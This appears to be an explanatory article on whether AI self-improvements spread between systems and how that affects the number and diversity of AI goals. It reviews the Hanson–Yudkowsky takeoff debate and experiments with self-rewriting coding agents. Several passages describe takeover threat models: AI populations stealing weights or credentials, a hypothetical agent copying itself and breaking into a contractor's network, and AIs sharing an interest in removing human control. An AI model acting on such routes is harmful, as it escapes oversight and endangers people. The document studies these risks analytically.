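# Spread of capabilities and self-improvements between AI systems, and the diversity of their goals

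## What does it mean for an AI's improvements to spread, and why ask about goals?

Capabilities spread between AI systems when something that makes one system more capable, such as a trained model, code or a technique, reaches another. It may arrive by sale, gift, publication, copying or theft. People have argued about this since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The answer affects how many powerful AI systems there will be and how many different goals they will pursue.

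A recent experiment shows the process on a small scale. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a coding agent, a program that gives a language model a programming task, runs the commands the model outputs, and returns the results to it until the model stops. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent attempted exercises from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming problems in several languages. It then received records of its attempts and was told to edit its own source code to do better. Each edited version went into an archive, from which the procedure picked promising versions to edit again. The first version solved 50.8% of a 60-exercise subset. After 24 rewrites and 200 test runs, which took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, the best version solved 93.2%. The language model never changed, so all the gain came from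 the code around it.

Other copies of the same agent could gain from such edits, since a program is easy to copy, but so could agents that run on a different company's model. Liu and colleagues took code that had evolved in the same way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and replaced Qwen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese firm. On 60 tasks, DeepSeek scored 45.0% with the original code and 75.0% with the evolved code. Qwen, which had made the edits, gained only 10 points from them, no doubt partly because it started higher and had less room to improve. The project's code is public, so a competitor, a hobbyist or another AI agent can download it.

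### What moves, and who moves it

The largest thing that can spread is a whole model. A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies them gets everything the model can do, along with whatever habits training left in it. They don't need to understand how the model works, but they do need enough hardware to run it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on populations of AI systems, lists several ways such a population could grow. Its members could acquire computing power and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. They could also steal and run the weights of a closed model, use stolen access credentials, or recruit an AI that is already running.

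A scaffold is much smaller. It consists of the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent, and many researchers call it a harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a 49-line harness and let the model rewrite it over five rounds. The result had 430 lines, which is small enough to fit in an email. The additions included a limit on overlong command output, a way to condense old conversation history, and an independent review of the work. The agent's average score on tasks it had not seen rose by about 5 points, which put it level with Codex, the harness OpenAI's engineers had built.

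However, copying a scaffold is easier than benefiting from it. Shah (2026) argues in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that an agent's success depends as much on the scaffold, or harness, as on the weights, but that a harness tuned for one model often stalls or does worse on another. Some rewrites don't even help the model that made them. When the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna went through Xu's procedure, it finished below its starting score.

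Learned knowledge, meaning the facts, notes and records that an agent builds up as it works, can also spread. The agents in Xu's experiment kept a file of notes on which edits had worked and which earlier judgments needed correcting. The file carried over from each round to the next, and another agent could read it too.

Methods and insights can spread without any files being copied. In an earlier experiment of the same type, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent came up with the idea of making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. Anybody who has read that sentence can build the feature without seeing the original code. Insights also moved between agents inside the Mendel Gödel Machine without any source files being shared. One kind of rewrite showed a failing agent how an agent from another branch of the archive had handled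 the same task, and asked it to work out what was worth adopting and write its own version. When Liu and colleagues switched off this kind of rewrite, the final score dropped from 93.2% to 74.6%. They had the budget for few repeat runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but to a good extent the system improved because its agents learned from each other.

Two training techniques also spread capabilities between AI systems. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A law firm that fine-tunes a general model on its own contracts gets a model with new weights, but most of that model's capabilities come from the original developer's work. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and trains the student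 to produce similar ones. This requires only ordinary paid access to the teacher, so its capabilities can spread even if its weights are never shared.

Several parties can therefore spread an improvement. The AI itself might pass a technique to another agent. Its developer can sell the improvement, publish it or build it into the next model. A customer can fine-tune a model, or move a scaffold from one vendor's model to another's. A rival can imitate what it observes from outside, or steal the improvement. The AI's willingness to share matters only for the first of these routes, at least while people still control the others.

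### Capability, goal and disposition

A capability is something an AI system can do, whatever it uses the ability for. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour consistently works towards, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody can reliably identify a neural network's goals by inspecting it, so researchers mostly measure dispositions, which are tendencies in behaviour such as how often a model cheats on a test or which of two outcomes it prefers. Dispositions are only partial evidence of goals, because a model that behaves well in a test may have the goal of behaving well or just the goal of passing.

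Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that becoming more capable need not push a system towards any particular goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that, some odd cases aside, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones training will produce. Bostrom adds that giving an AI a goal of one's choice might still be hard.

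Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Two systems can therefore behave alike for a long time while pursuing different final goals.

A capability can spread from one AI system to another without the goal it served before. A better tool for editing files helps both an agent that repairs software and an agent that plants vulnerabilities in it. Whether the goal spreads too depends on what is transferred, because an AI's goal may come from more than one part of the system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces an AI's objectives to its training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests and the AI's accumulated memories. Training changes the weights, but the instructions, requests and memories reach the model through the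 scaffold, so someone who copies only the weights does not copy them.

### Local takeoff, collective takeoff and singleton

Much of the writing on this subject concerns takeoff, a period of very fast growth in AI capability. In a local takeoff, one system or project grows this way and leaves the others behind. Hanson describes the usual version in *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In this version, a small team finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, which helps the team and the AI find several more. Within days to months, the AI is better at innovating, or at stealing, than the rest of the world economy. Hanson finds this about as likely as a "super-villain comic book plot". It would also require the team to keep its innovations secret until the AI was that far ahead.

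In a collective takeoff, the fast growth happens across many systems that trade or share improvements. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, gives an economic argument for this by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. While one AI improves itself, everyone else is improving too, so it does best to specialise in what it is good at and buy the rest. People could still be left behind. If a digital mind thought a thousand times as fast as a human, a job that felt like an hour's wait when another digital mind did it would feel like a month and a half's wait when a human did it. Such minds would come to deal mainly with one another, and Hall imagined their economy growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade.

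Whether power concentrates or spreads may depend on what drives AI progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if better AI software alone drives it, power will by default concentrate in one company or country. If advances in chip technology and chip production also drive it, many countries and industries would be involved.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can displace. As Bostrom (2005) defined the term in *What is a Singleton?*, it could be a democratic world republic, or a world government over an enormous variety of agents, each with its own aims. So it need not be a single machine with one goal that won a local takeoff. A singleton could even form without a winner, if every sufficiently advanced agent came to accept the same values. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of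 Catastrophic AI Risk"*, likewise treats the type of takeoff and the number of AIs as separate variables.

The amount of spread and the number of goals also vary separately. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, distinguishes the concentration of AI development from the concentration of control. A handful of firms may build all the leading models while billions of users decide what those models do.

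| | Few goals | Many goals |
|---|---|---|
| Little spread | One team's AI outgrows the world and keeps its innovations secret, as in the scenario that Hanson doubts | A few firms keep the best models to themselves but let users direct them to their own ends (Barnett) |
| Much spread | Copies of one model run everywhere and all work towards the same outcome | AIs with different owners and purposes specialise, trade and share insights (Sotala) |

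The bottom row matters most because goals have to stay different for widely spread capabilities to produce many independent powers that check each other. If the weights spread and the goal is in the weights, every new copy adds to the resources behind a single goal. If scaffolds or insights spread instead, each receiver can become more capable and keep the goal it had.

This is also why people worried about AI risk need to ask about goals as well as market shares. Barnett argues that the common fear of all powerful AIs merging into a single agent and seizing control of the world becomes less plausible where many people can direct AI systems towards different ends, even if few firms build the systems.

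### Three different counts

The question "How many AIs will there be?" can refer to the number of AI systems, independent agents, or goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of counting AIs with a story about a home internet connection in 2030. The owner accepts an offer to speed it up, and an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to probe the neighbourhood. In the process, an AI breaks into a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, each with its own task and memory. This has to be settled before the right agent can be penalised under the law, and inspecting the software doesn't settle it, since the copies may have identical or competing goals.

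The best way to count AI systems, or tell them apart, depends on the purpose. *Ecology of AI Agents* counts active systems, so weights on an idle disk don't count, and a controller and its internal subagents count as one unit as long as they act as one system. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that distinct individuals are hard to count when systems can be cloned or forked and aren't tied to particular hardware, and considers adding up computation instead. Bostrom suggested that where software agents can swap memories and download skills, it may make more sense for some purposes to tell them apart by their final values than by body, memory or ability.

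If a company runs a million copies of one model on a single project, there are a million systems. There may be one agent if the copies coordinate closely, or a million if each keeps its own memory and makes its own decisions. In either case, all the copies can have the same goal. If the company instead rents them to a thousand customers, each with a different project, there may be up to a thousand goals, even though the weights are the same.

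"The same goal" is also ambiguous. A million assistants that each try to help their own user have the same disposition, but they work towards different outcomes, which conflict wherever their users' interests do. A million copies that all pursue one particular state of the world don't have this conflict. A useful measure of goal diversity also has to give more weight to goals with more resources behind them, because simply counting systems treats a hobbyist's agent the same as one that controls a tenth of the world's computing power.

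Whether the world ends up with many AI goals or few depends first on whether an improvement made in one AI system works in others. If it doesn't, growth stays local whether or not anyone wants to share it. If it does, a highly capable AI might share the improvement or guard it. Guarding it works only if nothing leaks, so it also matters how quickly improvements spread through sale, imitation and theft. Spread leaves many goals if the receiving systems keep their own, but copies a single goal if that goal comes with the capability. The AI systems in use today give some evidence of how alike their goals already are. Even if many goals survive, the variety might not protect people, because AIs that disagree about everything else could still have a common interest in taking control away from humans.

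## Can an improvement made in one AI work in a different one?

In 2008 most AI programs had so little in common that an improvement to one seemed unlikely to work in another. That December, Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* and its sequel, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, that an AI's improvements would mostly stay inside it, which would make a local takeoff more likely. Hanson replied three days after the sequel. Eighteen years of AI development now allow a fairly good check on both men's predictions.

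### Yudkowsky's case that improvements stay put

Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea of a collective takeoff among specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, which he attributed to Hanson, though he admitted he might have misread him. Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists would exist, and compared them to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that a human ability like biological research draws on many parts of the mind, so an AI that had it could learn many other jobs too.

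Yudkowsky's main objection was that in 2008 nobody could buy knowledge in a form that was ready to plug into a new AI program. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but the program had to draw its own lessons from them. He called this ready-to-use knowledge "cognitive content", meaning what a system has already worked out from its data.

He thought this content was hard to trade because each AI would store it in its own way. Suppose two AIs run the same source code and both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. Nothing makes the two concepts take the same internal form, so neither AI can simply copy the other's thoughts. They could look at the apple together, note which concept each has for it, and build up a common language. That would take a fair amount of work even with identical code, and far more with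 different architectures. It would usually be easier to give the second AI the raw data and let it relearn everything, and cheaper computing would make this more attractive.

Yudkowsky argued that changes to source code would face the same barrier. An AI that rewrites one of its own routines can fit the new version to the rest of its program, but that version may not fit another AI's program, which has different parts. The improvements would therefore mostly benefit the AI that made them, which could use them to find further improvements that would also stay inside it. If AI projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008, he concluded, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread".

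Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Copies of one AI might trade content if their designers built them to do so. Abstract insights, such as a new algorithm for a task that many minds perform, would be easier to trade than code. But an AI could use such an insight only if it understood what the algorithm was for and how to build it in, so it would have to be capable of AI theory. Yudkowsky expected an AI's growth to jump at about that point. In *Hard Takeoff* he described the required ability as rewriting a standard AI textbook, not just one's own code. Many different AIs could therefore trade insights only if they all reached that level before any took off. Even then, he thought, humans could not take part, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

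### Hanson's reply, and what Yudkowsky conceded

In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that the variety of AI designs in 2008 reflected an immature technology. He wrote that almost every new technology starts out in many styles, and gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail as examples of styles that died out. He argued that people learn what works, popular approaches benefit from having many users, and those who stick with odd standards become marginal. Yudkowsky had based his impression partly on designs presented at conferences on human-level AI. Hanson thought such visionaries were bound to produce incompatible designs, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code.

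Hanson also disagreed that a good architecture fed with raw data would ever be enough. He thought a capable AI would also need a great deal of accumulated content, so loners who start from scratch would rarely beat groups that pool their improvements. His example of pooling was Cyc, a long-running project whose staff enter common-sense facts into a database by hand.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. But human ancestors did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

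He then described two extremes for AI. In the local one, AIs cannot exchange content, a few leading projects keep their research secret, and the first to find a crucial algorithm turns a seven-day lead into an unbeatable one. In the global one, successful techniques have replaced the rest, leaving many similar AIs that trade content and code freely and each get most of their improvements from outside.

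Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local extreme, but incompatibility was only a minor reason. His main reason was that he expected the returns on self-improvement to be so large that the leader would win regardless of other conditions. If a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, for instance, no rival would be likely to find it in the same five seconds. He partly conceded the point about compatibility. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's argument, persuaded him that a takeoff across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

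### A common design and a common language

AI architectures did converge. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of similar layers that combine information from different tokens. The model then uses the result to predict the next token. Many image and speech systems use the same design, so a better way of building or training transformers can help a large part of the industry.

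*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions written about fifteen years after the debate began, concludes that Hanson clearly won on this question. It also notes that developers routinely take a network trained to process text or images and build it into a system for some other task, which is close to the off-the-shelf content that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008. The review adds that humans were doing all this trading, because no AI was yet enough of an agent to do it. Experiments with self-improving coding agents show that this has since changed.

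Unlike Yudkowsky's two AIs, language models also start with a common language for apples and most other things, because they learn from human writing. One model can write down an insight and another can read it, even if they work differently inside. Program code is text too, which is why a scaffold that Alibaba's Qwen model had rewritten could help DeepSeek's model.

A written explanation passes on a conclusion more easily than a skill. Distillation gets around this by training a student model on enough of a teacher model's answers to convey some of the skill behind them. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, since the student does its own learning from data. However, he doesn't seem to have considered that the data could come from another AI and carry much of what that AI had learned.

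### Averaging the weights of related models

Researchers can combine what some models have learned without using any text. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) merged three published models that specialise in mathematics, programming and logic. Developers had made all three from the same model with 1.5 billion weights by training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Each weight in the merged model was the mean of the three weights in the same position, and the merged model received no further training.

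They scored it on six benchmarks with the formula

score = Σ(x − b) / Σ(u − b),

where x is the merged model's result on a benchmark, b is the original model's and u is that of the best specialist. A score of 0 means no improvement on the original, and 1 means that the total gain equals what the best specialist on each benchmark would achieve. The merged model scored 0.87. It beat all three specialists on both programming tests, with 64.9% on one of them against 62.0% for the best specialist. It did less well on a set of logic puzzles, where it got 46.3% and the logic specialist 52.8%.

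Averaging works here because the specialists started from identical weights, so a weight in a given position still has much the same function in all of them. This resembles Yudkowsky's exception for copies built to share, except that the specialists' developers didn't need to plan for sharing. They only had to start from the same published model. Any popular open-weight model can thus be the starting point for a group of models between which developers can transfer improvements in this way.

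The method fails outside the family. Models of different sizes have no matching positions to average, and in models trained separately from the start, the same position can serve quite different functions.

### Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

Two separately trained networks each represent an apple as a list of numbers, called a representation, and there is no reason for the two lists to match. But the relations between lists might match. If both networks place apples close to pears and far from lorries, somebody could try to work out a translation. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the coordinates differ between networks while the distances inside each network stay consistent.

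In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some process images and others text. If so, translating between different networks' representations should become easier as AI advances. Later tests support only part of this.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), calculates the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network, then rates how well the two networks' similarities agree, from 0 to 1. Wider networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more agreement by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and since researchers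 usually report the best match, this also raises the score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a text about a bridge, and measured the similarity again. If s is the raw score and τ is a level that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

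They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Before the correction, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in CKA with model size. They also found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both networks and counted how many were the same, which would be about 1% by chance. The correlation between this overlap and capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction, although the distances to the neighbours differed between the networks.

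The agreement also extends beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable models generally had more of the tree's links in common, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

So different networks increasingly group the same things together, but the distances between those things match much less closely. A translation between networks is therefore plausible but probably not exact, because rotating one network's space onto the other's would fit perfectly only if the distances matched. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

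Two language models can also process a question similarly in their earlier layers and differently in their later ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its internal state first gave some indication of whether the answer would be right. Across 14 models, the average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The length of a model's lists can affect these raw scores, but it doesn't change from layer to layer, so it can't easily explain the drop.

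Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from their common design. Researchers have found the same limit in model stitching, where they join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. This works when the join is in the early or middle layers, but fails when it is in the late layers.

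### Moving knowledge with a linear map

In October 2026 Fang and colleagues tested whether a translation could transfer useful knowledge. The student was the original 1.5-billion-weight model from their merging experiment. The teachers were three separately developed 7-billion-weight models, one each for mathematics, programming and logic. The student represented each token with 1,536 numbers and the teachers used 3,584, so their representations could not be compared directly.

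For each training problem, the student wrote an answer, which the teacher for that subject then processed. Training pushed the student's predictions of the next token towards the teacher's. It also pushed the student's internal state in the last layer towards the teacher's, after a linear map had converted the student's state into a list of 3,584 numbers. Each of these numbers is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original state.

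Fang and colleagues fitted the first version of the map to about 121,000 pairs of student and teacher states, taken from 42 of the student's answers. This is Yudkowsky's apple procedure on a large scale, since both networks processed the same text and the pairs of states served as a dictionary. The map kept changing during training. The correction to internal states was gradually reduced to zero over the first 21 of 62 training steps, and the finished student works without the map.

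| | Score | Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0 | 29.2% | 39.9% |
| Internal states only | −0.05 | 25.6% | 35.3% |
| Predictions only | 0.16 | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| Both | 0.26 | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| Best teacher on each benchmark | 1 | 64.4% | 74.3% |

The combination beat both controls on all six benchmarks. A larger, non-linear map scored 0.27, so the simple map did almost as well. But the internal states helped only as a supplement, and used alone they left the student slightly worse than before. Most of the gap between the student and its teachers remained, though the training run was short, at 62 steps.

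The same student learned far better from the three small specialists, which were its close relatives, than from the 7-billion-weight teachers. It scored higher on all six benchmarks, even though the larger teachers were stronger on five of them. The larger teachers' size may be part of the reason, but their internal representations also differed more from the student's. CKA between the student and the specialists was about 0.99 through most layers, while CKA between the student and the larger teachers fell to about 0.12 in the middle layers.

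Even related models can be difficult to learn from. In an experiment that used only internal states, Fang and colleagues mixed corrections from all three specialists in each training step, and the student's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 84% to 10% within 30 steps. When each step used corrections from only one specialist, accuracy rose to about 92% by the end of training.

The larger teachers are also more similar to the student than "separately developed" suggests. They all share its basic design, number of layers and way of dividing text into tokens, and two are further-trained versions of the third. We should not expect a linear map to work as well between models that differ in all these respects.

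### Which parts of each argument held

Yudkowsky's exception for AIs that can do AI theory now applies. Today's models read research papers, write training code and run experiments, and the agents described earlier found ways to improve their own scaffolds. Such systems can use an insight explained in a paragraph of English, and coding agents routinely adapt code to programs with a different structure. Models from several companies reached this level without any one of them first getting far ahead. Growth might still jump once AIs can do all of AI research without people, so his expectation of a sudden acceleration could still prove correct.

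Hanson was right that AI would settle on common designs and that developers would build on each other's work. He was wrong to see promise in Cyc, as the review of the debate also finds, because modern systems don't need its hand-written facts. They did inherit an enormous amount of human knowledge, as he said they must, but from ordinary text, which is closer to how Yudkowsky thought an AI would learn.

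Most improvements can pass from one AI to another as text, code or training data, none of which requires the two AIs to have the same concept of, for example, an apple. Yudkowsky was right that capable AIs would be generalists, and largely right about raw internal content, which moves easily within a family of models but with difficulty outside it. He was wrong to conclude from this that improvements would stay local.

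This removes one argument for local takeoff but leaves the one Yudkowsky considered more important by 2013. If self-improvement increases capabilities quickly enough, a leader could get far ahead before anyone copies its discoveries, however compatible the other systems are. Keeping those discoveries secret would improve its chances.

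## How well do self-improvements carry over in experiments?

One AI's improvement can work in another because the two share common designs and a common language. Most experiments on how often this happens use coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. These experiments test three different things, often all called "transfer". An improvement can carry over to another task, such as from repairing Python projects to writing C++. It can carry over to another run of the same system, or another branch of the same run, so the system doesn't have to find it twice. It can also carry over to a different model.

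Only transfer to a different model is direct evidence about spread between AI systems. An improvement that carries over only to new tasks makes the agent more useful to its owner but doesn't improve anyone else's AI.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the editing. The system repeats four steps 80 times:

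1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

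An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless one that solves a fifth of them has about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine children, the two are level. Weak agents therefore get a turn now and then. This turned out to matter, because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified passed through two dips in performance.

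Over a run of about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Without the archive, when each new agent simply replaced the last, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. When the original agent did all the editing, the score reached 39.0%, so some of the gain came from agents becoming better at editing agents.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

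### New tasks and new runs

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because it practises programming, which is also the skill it needs to modify itself. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, wouldn't make a system better at reprogramming itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the step in which o1 proposes improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits by combining two agents in one editable program, called a hyperagent. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

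Zhang and colleagues ran this system five times on two jobs at once: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During these runs, the hyperagents acquired a tracker that recorded which versions had scored well, and a memory file of conclusions and plans. They then moved one hyperagent from each run to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and scored it by the share of its grades that matched a human expert's.

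One test froze the meta agents and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original meta agent had a median score of 0.0 (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.130), while meta agents with experience from earlier tasks reached 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630). Experienced meta agents did almost as well when they started from an inexperienced task agent, at 0.620, but experienced task agents with the original meta agent reached only 0.100. This suggests that the agents mostly carried over their method of improving, rather than skill at the earlier tasks. The score of zero exaggerates the contrast, though. The starting agents scored zero because they didn't output grades in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning that format.

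In the other test, the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that began with the inherited methods reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and those that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), a difference that is not statistically significant. The fresh systems had found improvements that were about as good as the inherited ones. This suggests that an AI could not stay ahead for long by keeping such methods to itself, at least when the methods are as simple as a score log and a memory file.

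*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically how far gains carry over. It compared three methods: ACE, which maintains a written playbook; AHE, from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which also rewrites tools and code; and hyperagents. Agents practised one of six games while the language model stayed fixed, then took increasingly unfamiliar tests. Most tests had 18 cases, one for each combination of method and game.

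| Test after practice | Cases with a higher score than before |
|---|---|
| Same examples again | 10 of 18 |
| New examples, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder examples | 14 of 18 |
| Different game, same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| Different game, different main skill (hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Practice nearly always helped with new examples of the same game. It helped only about half the time with a different game that needs the same main skill, and in seven cases it made the agent worse. The effect also depended on which game the agent practised. With all three methods, practising a game called Hero improved performance at one called Sweepmine, but practising Sweepmine worsened performance at Hero.

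The lessons that the agents kept help explain this. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort all 915 by how widely they applied. Lessons that applied beyond a single game made up 14.2% for ACE, 7.8% for AHE and 36.5% for hyperagents. None of the 915 changed the improvement method itself, even though hyperagents are free to rewrite theirs. In a follow-up on one game, Xu and colleagues tested variants that explicitly allowed such changes, and such changes made up 20.5% to 45.2% of what the agents kept. Whether an agent develops portable methods of improvement may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers set the task.

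### Sharing inside one population

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a good idea in one branch of the archive stays in that branch. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let branches share ideas by evolving agents in pairs. Before each rewrite, both agents receive the same pool of records. For each agent, the pool contains the code changes that produced it, a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Each agent then uses the whole pool to edit its own code.

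Weng and colleagues compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. Sharing raised the final score from 56.7% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 68.3% to 88.3% on Polyglot. They also identified nine new tools that had driven the gains. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, while the best agent without sharing had five. The population without sharing had also discovered the other four, but in branches its best agent did not descend from. Sharing also helped the rest of the population. The fifth-best agent with sharing scored 58.3% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than the best agent without it.

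These agents pass on raw records, so the receiver has to work out which change made the difference. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC had a model condense each change into a short description, such as adding a retry when the output is malformed. The system stores each description with how much higher or lower the child agent scored than its parent. Before the next rewrite, the agent receives up to five changes that helped in other branches and up to five that did the most harm.

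The failure records were useful. The full system solved 45% of Polyglot. When Bhutani and colleagues replaced the failure records with shuffled ones of the same length, it solved 38%, so the gain came from the records' content and not just from a longer prompt. With no shared records, it solved 28%. Part of the 17-point gap between the full system and the one without sharing arose because the sharing system switched to a different language model partway through, which its rules allowed. With the model held fixed, the sharing system solved 34%.

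Across five kinds of work, Bhutani and colleagues' system produced its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer generations than hyperagents did. For most of these comparisons, they used published hyperagent results instead of rerunning hyperagents. Their system also didn't always use less computing. On mathematics grading, it used 2.4 times as many tokens.

Bhutani and colleagues warn that sharing spreads errors as readily as gains, since one mislabelled record can misdirect every branch. The benchmark scores don't show this drawback. A change that makes agents more cautious might lower their score, and the system would then record it as a failure and steer the whole population away from it.

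These results support one premise of a collective takeoff, that agents improve faster when they pool what they find. But the agents in each population descend from one ancestor, and one team of researchers runs them and chooses their models, so they are more like colleagues than rival AIs.

### Moving an improvement to a different model

Liu and colleagues tested whether improvements spread between models by running their original and evolved scaffolds on DeepSeek instead of Qwen. Zhang and colleagues had done the same kind of test with the Darwin Gödel Machine. *SelfSearch* (2026), which describes a newer self-improving agent, tested two evolved scaffolds in each direction between OpenAI and DeepSeek models.

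| Experiment | Scaffold evolved with | Then run on | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| *SelfSearch*, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3%, 85.0% |
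| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 79.2%, 76.7% |

Every model did better with the evolved scaffold, but the gains ranged from about 1 to 40 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the scaffold evolved with its predecessor than the predecessor did. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score but barely improved either Claude model's. The Claude models started with scores more than twice as high as o3-mini's, so perhaps the scaffold mainly fixed weaknesses that o3-mini had and they didn't.

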